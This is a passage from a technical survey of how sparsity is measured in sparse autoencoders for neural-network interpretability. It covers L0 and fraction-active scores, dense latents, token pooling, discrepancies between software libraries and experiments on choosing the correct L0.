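Other studies also find that the two numbers matter separately. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the list of network activations. The smallest had broad concepts, the largest had many dead ones, and the middle size gave the best balance. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) uses SAEs to find topics in document collections, with an automated test of whether a concept's label could predict its activations on new text. The share of concepts that passed fell as the number of active concepts per document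 rose, and the effect of dictionary size depended on that number.

### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what we want to know. The last two columns of the table show how each score changes if we add dead concepts or duplicate the whole dictionary.

| Score | Question it answers | Adding dead concepts | Duplicating every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many concepts must someone read per input? | No change | Doubles |
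| L0 / K | On what share of inputs is the average concept active? | Falls | No change |
| L0 / live concepts | On what share of inputs is the average working concept active? | No change | No change |
| Description length (entropy version) | How much information does it take to send the activations? | No change | Doubles |
| CEA | How accurate is the classifier for the length of its concept list? | Falls | Falls |

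A fall in L0, either of the two fractions or description length means the description looks sparser or simpler, while a fall in CEA means a worse score.

For explanations of single inputs, L0 is the best default because it directly counts the concepts a reader has to consider. The fraction active is more useful for comparing lists of similar attributes, such as a full list and a random half of it. Readers can't calculate L0 from the fraction alone unless they know K. It is best to report L0, K and the number of dead concepts, along with the size of the sample used to find the dead ones, so that readers can calculate the fraction active among all concepts or among only those that aren't dead.

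## What the average runs over: inputs, tokens and individual concepts

L0 averages over the rows of the activation matrix. We can also go through the matrix column by column and ask how often each concept is active. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if concept j is active on input i and 0 otherwise. The activity rate of concept j is

fⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

With a threshold of 0.1, the running example becomes:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 | Active concepts |
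|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activity rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | |

The five activity rates add up to 1.5, which is also the average of the last column, L0(0.1). The two always agree, because both equal the number of ones in the table divided by N:

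Σⱼ fⱼ = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ = L0

Dividing by K confirms that the mean activity rate equals the fraction active, here 0.3.

Neuroscientists make the same distinction for brain cells. Population sparsity means that few cells respond to any one stimulus, and lifetime sparsity means that any one cell responds to few stimuli. Mudrik and Pitkow list them as separate types in *Sparsity and Sparse Coding*, a tutorial for Neuromatch Academy. For yes-or-no activity, the formula above relates the two averages, but their underlying distributions can be very different.

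### What the mean hides

The three dictionaries below have ten concepts each and the same L0.

| Dictionary | Activity rates | L0 | L0 / K | L0 / live concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten concepts at 20% | 2.0 | 20% | 20% |
| B | two at 95%, one at 10%, seven dead | 2.0 | 20% | 67% |
| C | two at 95%, eight at 1.25% | 2.0 | 20% | 20% |

In A, each active concept narrows the input to a fifth of the dataset. In B and C, two concepts are almost always on and make up most of the active concepts on any input, so a reader learns very little from them. Dividing by the number of live concepts reveals this problem in B but not in C.

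The entropy version of description length does separate A from C, giving 7.2 bits per input for A and 1.3 for C. But fewer bits count as simpler, so C scores better if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. We have to look at the activity rates themselves to find out which kind of dictionary we have.

### Activity-rate histograms

Researchers usually plot the rates as a histogram with a logarithmic axis, because some concepts are active thousands of times as often as others. Dead concepts need a separate bar, since a logarithmic axis has no zero.

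*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) fits a curve to the activity rates of concepts in SAEs released by Gao and colleagues. If we rank the concepts from most to least active, the rate at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/(r + 6.8) for a network the size of GPT-2 Small. This resembles Zipf's law for words, under which the r-th most common word appears about 1/r times as often as the most common one.

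Such a distribution is very uneven. For a dictionary of 20,000 concepts with an L0 of 32, the curve implies a mean activity rate of 0.16% but a median of 0.04%. About one concept in eight is active more often than the mean. The 33 most active concepts, 0.2% of the dictionary, are each active on more than 10% of tokens and together account for about 7 of the 32 concepts active on an average token.

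The fit was worse among the rarest concepts, beyond about rank 20,000. Ayonrinde suggests that these concepts are underused, and that a rarely active concept gets few training updates, becomes less useful and eventually dies. He calls a concept "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter of the dictionary and its rate is less than 60% of what the curve predicts. A count of dead concepts does not include the dying ones.

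### Very frequent concepts

Concepts that are active on more than 10% of tokens are called dense or high-frequency latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured activity rates on about 10 million tokens and found more dense latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, although there were hardly any at low L0.

Dense concepts are often hard to interpret, which led researchers to suspect that they were noise. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense concepts are a by-product of SAE training. They took an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and removed the directions of the SAE's dense concepts from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had very few dense concepts. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary concepts, the new SAE had many more dense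 ones. They got the same result with two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense concepts.

This is good evidence that dense concepts reflect something in the network's activations, but not that each one describes it correctly. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained with different random seeds find dense concepts in the same part of activation space, but that the individual concepts differ.

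Most dense concepts also have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active at the same time. This is probably because SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two concepts to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is positive on half the tokens and negative on the rest, each concept has an activity rate of 50%, even though the quantity is always present. PCA would represent it with one concept that is always active. The pair and the single PCA concept add the same amount to L0, but the pair adds twice as much to K.

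Sun and colleagues identified what some dense concepts do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the". Near the network's output, some raise or lower the probability of words that start with a particular letter. Layer 25 had 21 dense letter concepts, which were 20% of all its dense concepts. That implies about 105 dense concepts at that layer, which together add more than 10 to L0.

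Another group of concepts seems to have no fixed meaning. For example, one pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A single label for such a concept would be misleading, even if the concept activates clearly.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense concepts, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten most frequent concepts in a dictionary of 30 million. The dictionary came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of parts of a network from their input. Six of the ten had plausible interpretations, such as commas, newlines or content words. They did not form opposite pairs.

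### Penalising frequent concepts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train SAEs without dense concepts. They point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the mean activity rate. It gives training no reason to prefer dictionary A to dictionary C. They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the rate, so that a concept with activity rate f costs

f + f²/s

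where s is the rate above which the second term is the larger one. With s at 0.1, the total cost is 6 for A and about 20 for C. The new penalty largely eliminated dense concepts, and reconstruction at the same L0 became only slightly worse.

To judge whether the concepts were better, they weighted each concept's interpretability score by its activity rate. An unweighted average counts every concept equally, even those a reader will almost never see. Suppose the two frequent concepts in C score 0.1 and the other eight score 0.9. The unweighted average is 0.74, but the weighted average is 0.14, because the frequent concepts account for 1.9 of the 2.0 concepts active on an average input.

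On the weighted score, SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty is an improvement, because it may only split one frequent, meaningless concept into several rarer ones that are just as meaningless. It could also remove a real concept. A network plausibly needs to represent its position in the sentence on every token, and an SAE that cannot use a frequent concept for this has to represent position in a less natural way. Given the evidence from Sun and colleagues, it seems better to report how many dense concepts there are and how much of L0 they account for than to treat them all as defects.

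### Variation between inputs

The mean also hides differences between inputs. How much the count varies depends largely on the activation rule. Ayonrinde treats the rule as a way to distribute a fixed number of active entries over the activation matrix:

| Rule | Active concepts per input | Activity rate of each concept |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Fixed | Varies |
| Feature Choice | Varies | Fixed |
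| BatchTopK and Mutual Choice | Varies | Varies |

All of these rules fix L0 within a training batch. In Feature Choice, which Ayonrinde proposed, each concept is active on the m inputs where its pre-activation is highest, so none can be dead. The value of m differs between concepts and follows the fitted curve, because SAEs do not normally learn concepts that all activate at the same rate. Mutual Choice closely resembles BatchTopK.

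Fixing the number of active concepts per input can still leave activity unevenly distributed across concepts. Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data built from 1,024 very similar directions. Without a special method to revive dead concepts, TopK left more than 95% of the dictionary dead. If 16 concepts are active on each input and at most 51 are alive, the average live concept is active on more than 30% of inputs, even though each input uses only a small fraction of the dictionary.

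Some evidence suggests that different inputs benefit from different numbers of active concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found that, at an average of 32 active concepts, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The benefit seems to depend on training with a variable count. When *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) switched a TopK-trained SAE to a constant threshold that kept the same average count, the share of variance reconstructed fell slightly, from 0.858 to 0.851.

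### Concepts per token and concepts per text

L0 for a language model is usually a count per token, but someone who wants to understand a whole text has more concepts to read. Suppose an SAE gives these activations for a short sentence:

| Token | Story | Article | Animal | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| ate | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
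| fish | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Two concepts are active on each token, so L0 is 2. The ten active entries include only four distinct concepts, because "story" is active on every token and two others are active twice. The same distinction applies to images, where the rows may be patches.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the number of concepts to interpret in a text as the number of tokens times L0. This product is the number of active entries, ten in the example. It is an upper limit on the number of distinct concepts, and a very loose one for long texts. With 128 active concepts per token and a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, the product reaches the size of the dictionary after 256 tokens.

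How quickly the distinct count grows depends on the activity rates. If tokens were independent, the expected number of distinct concepts in a text of n tokens would be

Σⱼ (1 − (1 − fⱼ)ⁿ)

For ten tokens, the formula gives 8.9 distinct concepts for dictionary A and 2.9 for dictionary C, although both have an L0 of 2. The count is usually lower than this in real texts, because they stay on one subject and the same concepts recur.

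Over a large enough collection, the distinct count is the number of live concepts. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds that 130,246 of an SAE's 131,072 concepts, more than 99%, are active somewhere in a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. This count does not measure how sparse the description of any one sentence is.

A concept's activity rate also depends on whether it is measured per token or per document. A concept that is active on 1% of tokens would be active in 87% of 200-token documents if tokens were independent. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SAE concepts in place of words in a document search engine. Only 16 of their SAEs' 32,768 concepts were active on each token, yet some concepts were active in a very large share of documents.

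### Maximum and mean pooling

To describe a text with one list of activations, researchers combine the tokens' activations, which they call pooling. Maximum pooling keeps each concept's highest activation, and mean pooling takes its average. For the sentence about the cat:

| | Story | Article | Animal | Food | Active at ε = 0 | Active at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
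| Mean | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 4 | 3 |

With a threshold of zero, both methods count every concept that is active anywhere in the text, provided activations can't be negative. With a positive threshold, the mean can miss concepts that are active on few tokens, especially in long texts. For example, an activation of 2.0 on a single token in a 500-token text has a mean of only 0.004. Summing the activations avoids this dilution, but weak activations can then pass the threshold just because the text is long.

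The pooling method also changes which concepts rank highest. "Animal" is strongest by maximum and "story" by mean. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, examined how much this matters for messages in chatbot conversations by comparing the top 128 concepts by maximum with the top 128 by sum. Within a text, the sum ranks concepts in the same order as the mean.

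They also tried averaging the network's activations over the message before applying an SAE. This needs an SAE trained on such averages. That SAE had a reconstruction error of 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary per-token SAE given the averages. The new SAE had about 128 active concepts per message, regardless of the message's length.

In one test, a language model had to use the list of concepts to pick the right message out of ten. In another, it judged which of two lists described a message more completely.

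| Method | Correct message picked | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token SAE, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token SAE, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| SAE on averaged activations | 73.9% | 87.9% |

Taking the maximum favours unusual details, which identify a message well, while averaging the activations first favours properties of the whole message. For example, a chatbot wrongly answered a puzzle by saying that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The SAE on averaged activations had active concepts for incorrect answers, while the top concepts of the per-token SAE concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. All three lists contained 128 concepts, so their lengths did not reflect these differences.

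The best pooling method depends on the task. Clavié and colleagues found that the sum worked slightly but consistently better than the maximum for document search. They think this is because the sum takes repeated weak activations into account. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which compares texts across languages, scripts and wordings, uses only the last token's concepts. With maximum pooling, its scores were all close to 1.0, and with the mean they varied erratically between layers.

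Another option is to count the tokens on which each concept is strongly active. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) does this to find topics in documents. Its threshold for each concept is the 80th percentile of that concept's non-zero activations on a reference dataset. On the reference data, this keeps a fifth of each concept's activations, so L0 falls to a fifth of its original value and the concepts' activity rates relative to one another stay the same.

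Averaging over tokens can discard information that matters even when the reconstruction error is low. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, applied SAEs to robot-control networks, including π0.5, which processes 50 tokens for each sequence of movements. When they averaged over those tokens and put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05. The average did not distinguish approaching an object from handling it. Another network, SmolVLA, worked about equally well with or without averaging.

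## How software libraries compute sparsity

Researchers often compute these scores with a library function whose developers have already decided what counts as active, what to average over and whether to divide by K. Different developers have made different choices, and the scores from two functions called "sparsity" can even move in opposite directions.

### Interpreto: Sparsity and SparsityRatio

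Interpreto has two functions, `Sparsity` and `SparsityRatio`, both with a default threshold of 0. Its documentation defines the first as the total number of active entries in the activation matrix:

Sparsity = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(|zᵢⱼ| > ε)

Here 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. `SparsityRatio` divides this total by K. The running example has eight non-zero entries and five concepts, so the documented total is 8 and the documented ratio is 8/5 = 1.6.

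Both values depend on the size of the dataset. Listing each of the four inputs twice raises the total to 16 and the ratio to 3.2, although the description of every input stays the same. The 1.6 is the average number of inputs on which a concept is active, not a share.

The code published with the documentation in September 2025 computes a different value. It compares every entry with the threshold and averages the resulting ones and zeros over the whole matrix. This average already divides by N × K, so it is the fraction of entries that are active, 8/20 = 0.40. `SparsityRatio` divides it by K again, which gives 0.08.

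L0 is 2.0 here, which differs from all four of these numbers. The developers probably intended `Sparsity` to average over the inputs only, in which case it would return 2.0 and `SparsityRatio` would return the correct fraction active, 0.40. With the published code, users can recover L0 by multiplying `Sparsity` by K or `SparsityRatio` by K².

The second division is harmless when all the dictionaries have the same size, because it shrinks every score by the same factor. It causes trouble when the sizes differ:

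| Dictionary size | L0 | `Sparsity` (code) | `SparsityRatio` (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The first two dictionaries have the same number of active concepts. Dividing this count by K once makes the larger dictionary look ten times sparser, and there are arguments for and against this. Dividing by K twice makes it look a hundred times sparser, without justification. The third dictionary has half of its concepts active on every input, yet its `SparsityRatio` is lower than that of the first, which has a tenth active.

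Poché and colleagues released version 0.4.20 of the library on 20 March 2026. Interpreto's project page, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, still lists both functions. Versions later than the September 2025 code may implement them differently, so it is worth running the test at the end of this section on the installed version before using `SparsityRatio`.

In their paper on the library, Poché and colleagues write that they provide unit tests for all functions. A unit test runs a function on a small input and compares the result with an expected value. It can catch an extra division only if somebody works out the expected value from the formula instead of copying it from the function's output.

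How to read the result also depends on what counts as an input. For classifiers, Poché and colleagues recommend using the activations of one special token that summarises the text, and for models that generate text they recommend using every token. `Sparsity` averages over the rows it receives, so it gives a share per text for classifiers and per token for generative models.

The other setting is the threshold, which defaults to 0. This default works for SAEs and NMF. But the library also offers PCA and ICA, for which `Sparsity` will be close to 1 on almost any data unless the user chooses a higher threshold.

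### Overcomplete: L0 as a count of zeros

Most of the concept models in Interpreto come from another library, Overcomplete. Its documentation, the Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, describes the function `l0` as the average number of zero elements and lists `sparsity` as another name for it. A higher value therefore means sparser activations, the reverse of how SAE researchers normally use L0. Hurley and Rickard define L0 the same way as Overcomplete, so this isn't necessarily a mistake.

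In the running example, 12 of the 20 entries are zero, so the "average number" of zeros in the description could mean 3.0 per input or 0.60 per entry. A related function, `sparsity_eps`, adds a threshold, but the documentation gives no default for it. If the function counts entries close to zero, as its name and the definition of `l0` suggest, a threshold of 0.1 would give 3.5 per input or 0.70 per entry.

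The documentation's usage example shows how much the two meanings of L0 can differ. It uses 100 lists of 512 random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, in place of concept activations. Practically none of these numbers is exactly zero, so L0, computed as the average number of zeros, is 0. A reader who expects L0 to count active concepts would conclude that no concept is active, although all 512 are.

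Confusing the share of zero activations with the share of active concepts is easy to notice when the value is extreme. The Overcomplete project page shows how to set up a TopK SAE with 16,000 concepts that keeps 10 on each input. At least 99.9% of its activations are zero, and nobody would take that for the share of active concepts. Values near the middle are more likely to mislead. In the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues, readers can tell from the 0.95 for K-means that the text describes the measure backwards, but the 0.44 for NMF would be plausible as either share.

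Other functions in the same module differ in whether a higher score means a sparser list. As a list becomes sparser, `hoyer` increases and `l1_l2_ratio` decreases. `hoyer` returns one score per input, so the user still has to average the scores. `kappa_4` computes the kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far from it, so it usually increases with sparsity.

The Kempner Institute recommends the Hoyer score over the L1/L2 ratio because the ratio is sensitive to the number of dimensions. But dead concepts raise the Hoyer score and not the ratio, so the Hoyer score can be the worse choice for dictionaries with many dead concepts.

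The description of `dead_codes`, the function for dead concepts, mentions a percentage, but the listed return value is a tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers) that marks which concepts are dead. In the running example, this would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The usage example takes the mean of this tensor to get the share of dead concepts, here 0.2.

### Libraries that report a plain count

The `L0NormMetric` function in the sparse_autoencoder library (AI Safety Foundation, *L0 norm sparsity metric*) computes L0 in its usual sense, dividing the number of non-zero activations by the number of activation vectors. It uses no threshold and does not divide by K, so it gives 2.0 for the running example.

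`L0NormMetric` also averages correctly across batches of different sizes. Large datasets usually go through an SAE in batches, and the last one is often smaller than the rest. Suppose the four inputs of the running example form one batch, and a second batch has a single input with all five concepts active. The batch averages are 2.0 and 5.0, and their mean is 3.5. But the five inputs have 13 active entries in total, so L0 is 2.6. `L0NormMetric` returns 2.6 because it keeps running totals of active entries and inputs, and divides only at the end.

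If the SAE covers several parts of a network, the function returns a separate average for each part.

SAELens, a library for training SAEs, also uses L0 for the number of active concepts. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, BatchTopK SAEs in SAELens average 100 active concepts per input in each training batch unless the user sets a different k.

SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses raw counts too. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* describes SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 concepts at six levels of sparsity, with L0 ranging from about 20 to about 640, a factor of 32. Dividing L0 by dictionary size would give values from 0.03% to about 16%, a factor of more than 500, and much of that range would come from differences in dictionary size alone.

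SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* advises testing SAEs over a range of L0 values, such as 20 to 200, to check that an apparent improvement is not just an effect of sparsity. This requires a shared definition of L0. For an SAE with 16,000 concepts and an L0 of 100, a library that counts zeros per input would return 15,900.

### Names and directions

Much of the confusion arises because "sparsity" has more than one meaning. In numerical analysis, the sparsity of a matrix is the proportion of its elements that are zero, so a very sparse matrix has a sparsity close to 1 (SAS, *Hoyer's sparseness measure*, 2026). By that definition, the running example has a sparsity of 0.60, but the published code for Interpreto returns 0.40 as the sparsity of the same matrix. SAS also distinguishes sparsity from Hoyer's "sparseness", which describes a single list of numbers and depends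 on their sizes.

A higher sparsity score means a less sparse description, which makes more sense if we read the score as a measure of complexity, as Interpreto classifies it. Someone who sees only the function name would reasonably expect the opposite.

Libraries also use "sparsity ratio" for different quantities. SBERT, a library that turns texts into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, reports this score for models whose lists are mostly zeros. In one example, search queries have 40.0 active dimensions on average and a sparsity ratio of 0.9987, while documents have 206.2 and 0.9932. These figures are consistent with the ratio being the share of inactive dimensions, since both pairs would then imply lists of roughly 30,000 numbers. For the same queries, Interpreto's `SparsityRatio`, as coded in September 2025, would be about 0.00000004.

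The table compares the functions, with the threshold at its default or, for `sparsity_eps`, at 0.1.

| Function | What it returns | Sparser means | Default threshold | Divides by K? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreto `Sparsity`, documentation | Total active entries | Lower | 0 | No | 8 |
| Interpreto `Sparsity`, September 2025 code | Fraction active | Lower | 0 | Once | 0.40 |
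| Interpreto `SparsityRatio`, documentation | Total active entries / K | Lower | 0 | Once | 1.6 |
| Interpreto `SparsityRatio`, September 2025 code | Fraction active / K | Lower | 0 | Twice | 0.08 |
| Overcomplete `l0` and `sparsity`, documentation | Average number of zeros | Higher | Exact zeros only | Unclear | 3.0 or 0.60 |
| Overcomplete `sparsity_eps`, documentation | Probably the average number of near-zeros | Higher | None given | Unclear | 3.5 or 0.70 |
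| AI Safety Foundation `L0NormMetric`, code | Active concepts per input (L0) | Lower | 0 | No | 2.0 |

### A test matrix

We can check what a function computes by running it on a small matrix for which we know the answer, rather than relying on its name or description. The AI Safety Foundation's documentation includes such a matrix, with the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). `L0NormMetric` should return 1.5 for it, which confirms that the function averages over inputs. But the matrix has as many zeros as ones, so a function that counted zeros would also return 1.5.

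The following matrix avoids this problem. It has two inputs, five concepts and one very small activation:

```python
import torch

z = torch.tensor([[2.0, 0.0, 0.001, 0.0, 0.0],
                  [0.0, 1.0, 0.0,   0.0, 0.0]])
```

Each of the common definitions gives a different number, and so does each one with and without the small activation:

| The function computes | If 0.001 counts as active | If it does not |
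|---|---|---|
| Total active entries | 3 | 2 |
| Active concepts per input (L0) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total active entries / K | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fraction active | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fraction active / K | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Total zeros | 7 | 8 |
| Zeros per input | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Fraction inactive | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A value such as 0.7 from Overcomplete's `l0` is the fraction of activations that are zero, whereas a value such as 3.5 is the number of zeros per input.

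Interpreto's functions need one more step, because they expect a concept model and network activations and compute the concept activations themselves. A stand-in model that passes the matrix through unchanged solves this:

```python
from types import SimpleNamespace
from interpreto.concepts.metrics import Sparsity, SparsityRatio

stand_in = SimpleNamespace(
    _sanitize_activations=lambda a: a,
    encode_activations=lambda a: a,
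    concept_model=SimpleNamespace(nb_concepts=5),
)
print(Sparsity(stand_in).compute(z))
print(SparsityRatio(stand_in).compute(z))
```

The September 2025 code should print 0.3 and 0.06, apart from rounding. If the second number is 0.3, the installed version divides by K only once.

You can check how a function treats negative activations by running it on both `z` and `-z`. If the results differ, the function does not take absolute values, and it will miss the negative activations of methods such as PCA.

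## Experiments on how many concepts a sparse autoencoder should activate

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose a target L0, which can't be determined just by measuring L0 correctly. Researchers usually compare candidate values with a plot.

### The sparsity-reconstruction plot

To make the plot, researchers train SAEs of the same design at several levels of L0 and plot each one's reconstruction error against its L0. The points form a falling curve, because more active concepts can describe more of the network's activations. A design with a lower curve counts as better. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which trains SAEs on a weather-forecasting network, describes its curves as a Pareto front. This means that an SAE on the curve can only improve on one measure by getting worse on the other.

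Using the plot to compare sparse autoencoders means assuming that fewer active concepts are better at the same error, and that a lower error is better at the same L0. It also means treating L0 as a matter of preference, so that any reasonably low value will do.

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso dispute both assumptions in *Sparse but Wrong*, written in 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that the data determine a correct L0. An SAE forced below that L0 learns the wrong concepts, which reconstruct the activations better than the right ones would.

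### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody knows which concepts a real network uses, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from known ingredients, which I will call features to distinguish them from the concepts an SAE learns. Each feature has its own direction, and each input is the sum of the features active on it. The true L0 is the average number of active features per input. We have already met the main version, which has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. Its features are perpendicular to one another, and some tend to occur together while others tend to avoid each other. (The activity rates in the paper add up to about 9.9 instead of 11, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.)

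An SAE with 50 concepts learned the features exactly when trained at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every concept was a mixture of features, and the concepts for the most common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some concepts were mixtures but many were still correct.

They then built a correct dictionary by hand from the true feature directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong concepts. The trained SAEs also had lower errors than the correct dictionary at other L0 values below 11, so a researcher who used the plot to choose between them would reject the correct dictionary.

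This comparison puts the correct dictionary at a disadvantage, because at an L0 of 5 it has to leave out more than half of the active features. At an L0 of 11, it would reconstruct the inputs almost perfectly. The plot is therefore misleading mainly below the true L0, but we don't know the true L0 for a real network.

### Why too few active concepts mix features

A smaller version of the experiment used five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of features 1 to 4, which were otherwise unrelated to one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary, but training it at an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from that solution. Its learned versions of features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0, but none of one another.

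We can follow the reason step by step, assuming that active features have a strength of 1 and that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

1. Two features are active on average, but the SAE can activate only 1.8 concepts. It has to leave out at least a tenth of the active features.
2. Suppose features 0 and 1 are both active, but only concept 1 gets a place. With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and misses feature 0 completely, for a squared error of 1.
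3. Now tilt concept 1 slightly, so that it contains 0.1 of feature 0 for every unit of feature 1. The error on this input falls to 0.80.
4. The tilt does some harm on other inputs. If feature 0 is absent, the error rises from 0 to 0.01. If it is present and concept 0 is also active, the error rises from 0 to 0.02.

The gain in step 3 is ten to twenty times as large as the harm in step 4, so the tilt is a net gain even if the situation in step 2 is fairly rare. A smaller tilt makes this ratio larger, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the tilt while the harm shrinks with its square. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that training therefore pushes an SAE away from the correct dictionary whenever some inputs have more active features than the number of concepts the SAE can activate.

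The proof only requires that two features sometimes occur together, but in the experiments there was no mixing unless the features were correlated. When the correlation was negative, concepts 1 to 4 took on a negative amount of feature 0. The difference is probably because the proof covers SAEs without a constant term. A constant term can supply the average amount of feature 0 that goes missing. Concept 1 then only has to correct for feature 0 being more or less common than usual when concept 1 is active.

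Negative mixing could be widespread in language, since most topics rarely occur together. The paper's example is a concept for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Adding this concept's direction to a language model's activations to get more French poetry would also subtract Harry Potter, which may not correspond to anything meaningful in the model.

Mixing features in one concept can greatly reduce the error. In another of the paper's examples, feature A is active alone on 40% of inputs, A and B are active together on another 40%, and the SAE can activate one concept per input. With one concept for A and one for B, the average error is 0.4. If the first concept is instead a mixture of A and B in the ratio 60 to 40, the error falls to 0.154. One concept for A and one for the sum of A and B would bring the error to zero. B would then have no concept of its own, which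 would not be detectable from the error or L0.

When L0 is too high, the SAE can activate more features than it needs to represent the concepts in an input, and it can use the extra ones to combine several concepts into one feature. Many such combinations reconstruct the input equally well, so the correct features no longer give a lower reconstruction error.

An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. When the researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many concepts remained wrong. This suggests starting too high if the right value is uncertain.

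### A score based on decoder similarity

Without known features, we need another sign that L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the concept directions themselves. If many concepts have absorbed the same feature, their directions resemble one another. The decoder similarity score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of concepts:

c_dec = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

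Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The score uses the absolute value, so negative mixing raises it too.

In the five-feature case, the correct dictionary scores 0. Suppose concept 0 is still correct, but concepts 1 to 4 each have a similarity of 0.3 with feature 0. Then the four pairs that include concept 0 have a similarity of 0.3, and the other six pairs have a similarity of 0.3², or 0.09. The score is (4 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09)/10, or about 0.17.

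For the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the researchers represented the features in 40 dimensions, too few for all 50 to be perpendicular. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar result, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

A low score does not by itself show that the concepts are good. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained dictionary would also get a low score. Related concepts in a real network may also have similar directions for good reasons. The score is most useful for comparing trained SAEs that have the same dictionary size, use the same activations and differ only in L0.

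### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 concepts on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared the decoder similarity score with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a text is spam, from a network's activations. A sparse probe for an SAE is limited to a few concepts, so it works well if the SAE has concepts that closely match the label. For the probing, they used more than 100 tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

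The similarity score had a clear minimum for Llama, but for layer 5 of Gemma it was low and nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In both models it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing also worked best at an L0 of about 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because they learn a separate threshold for each concept.

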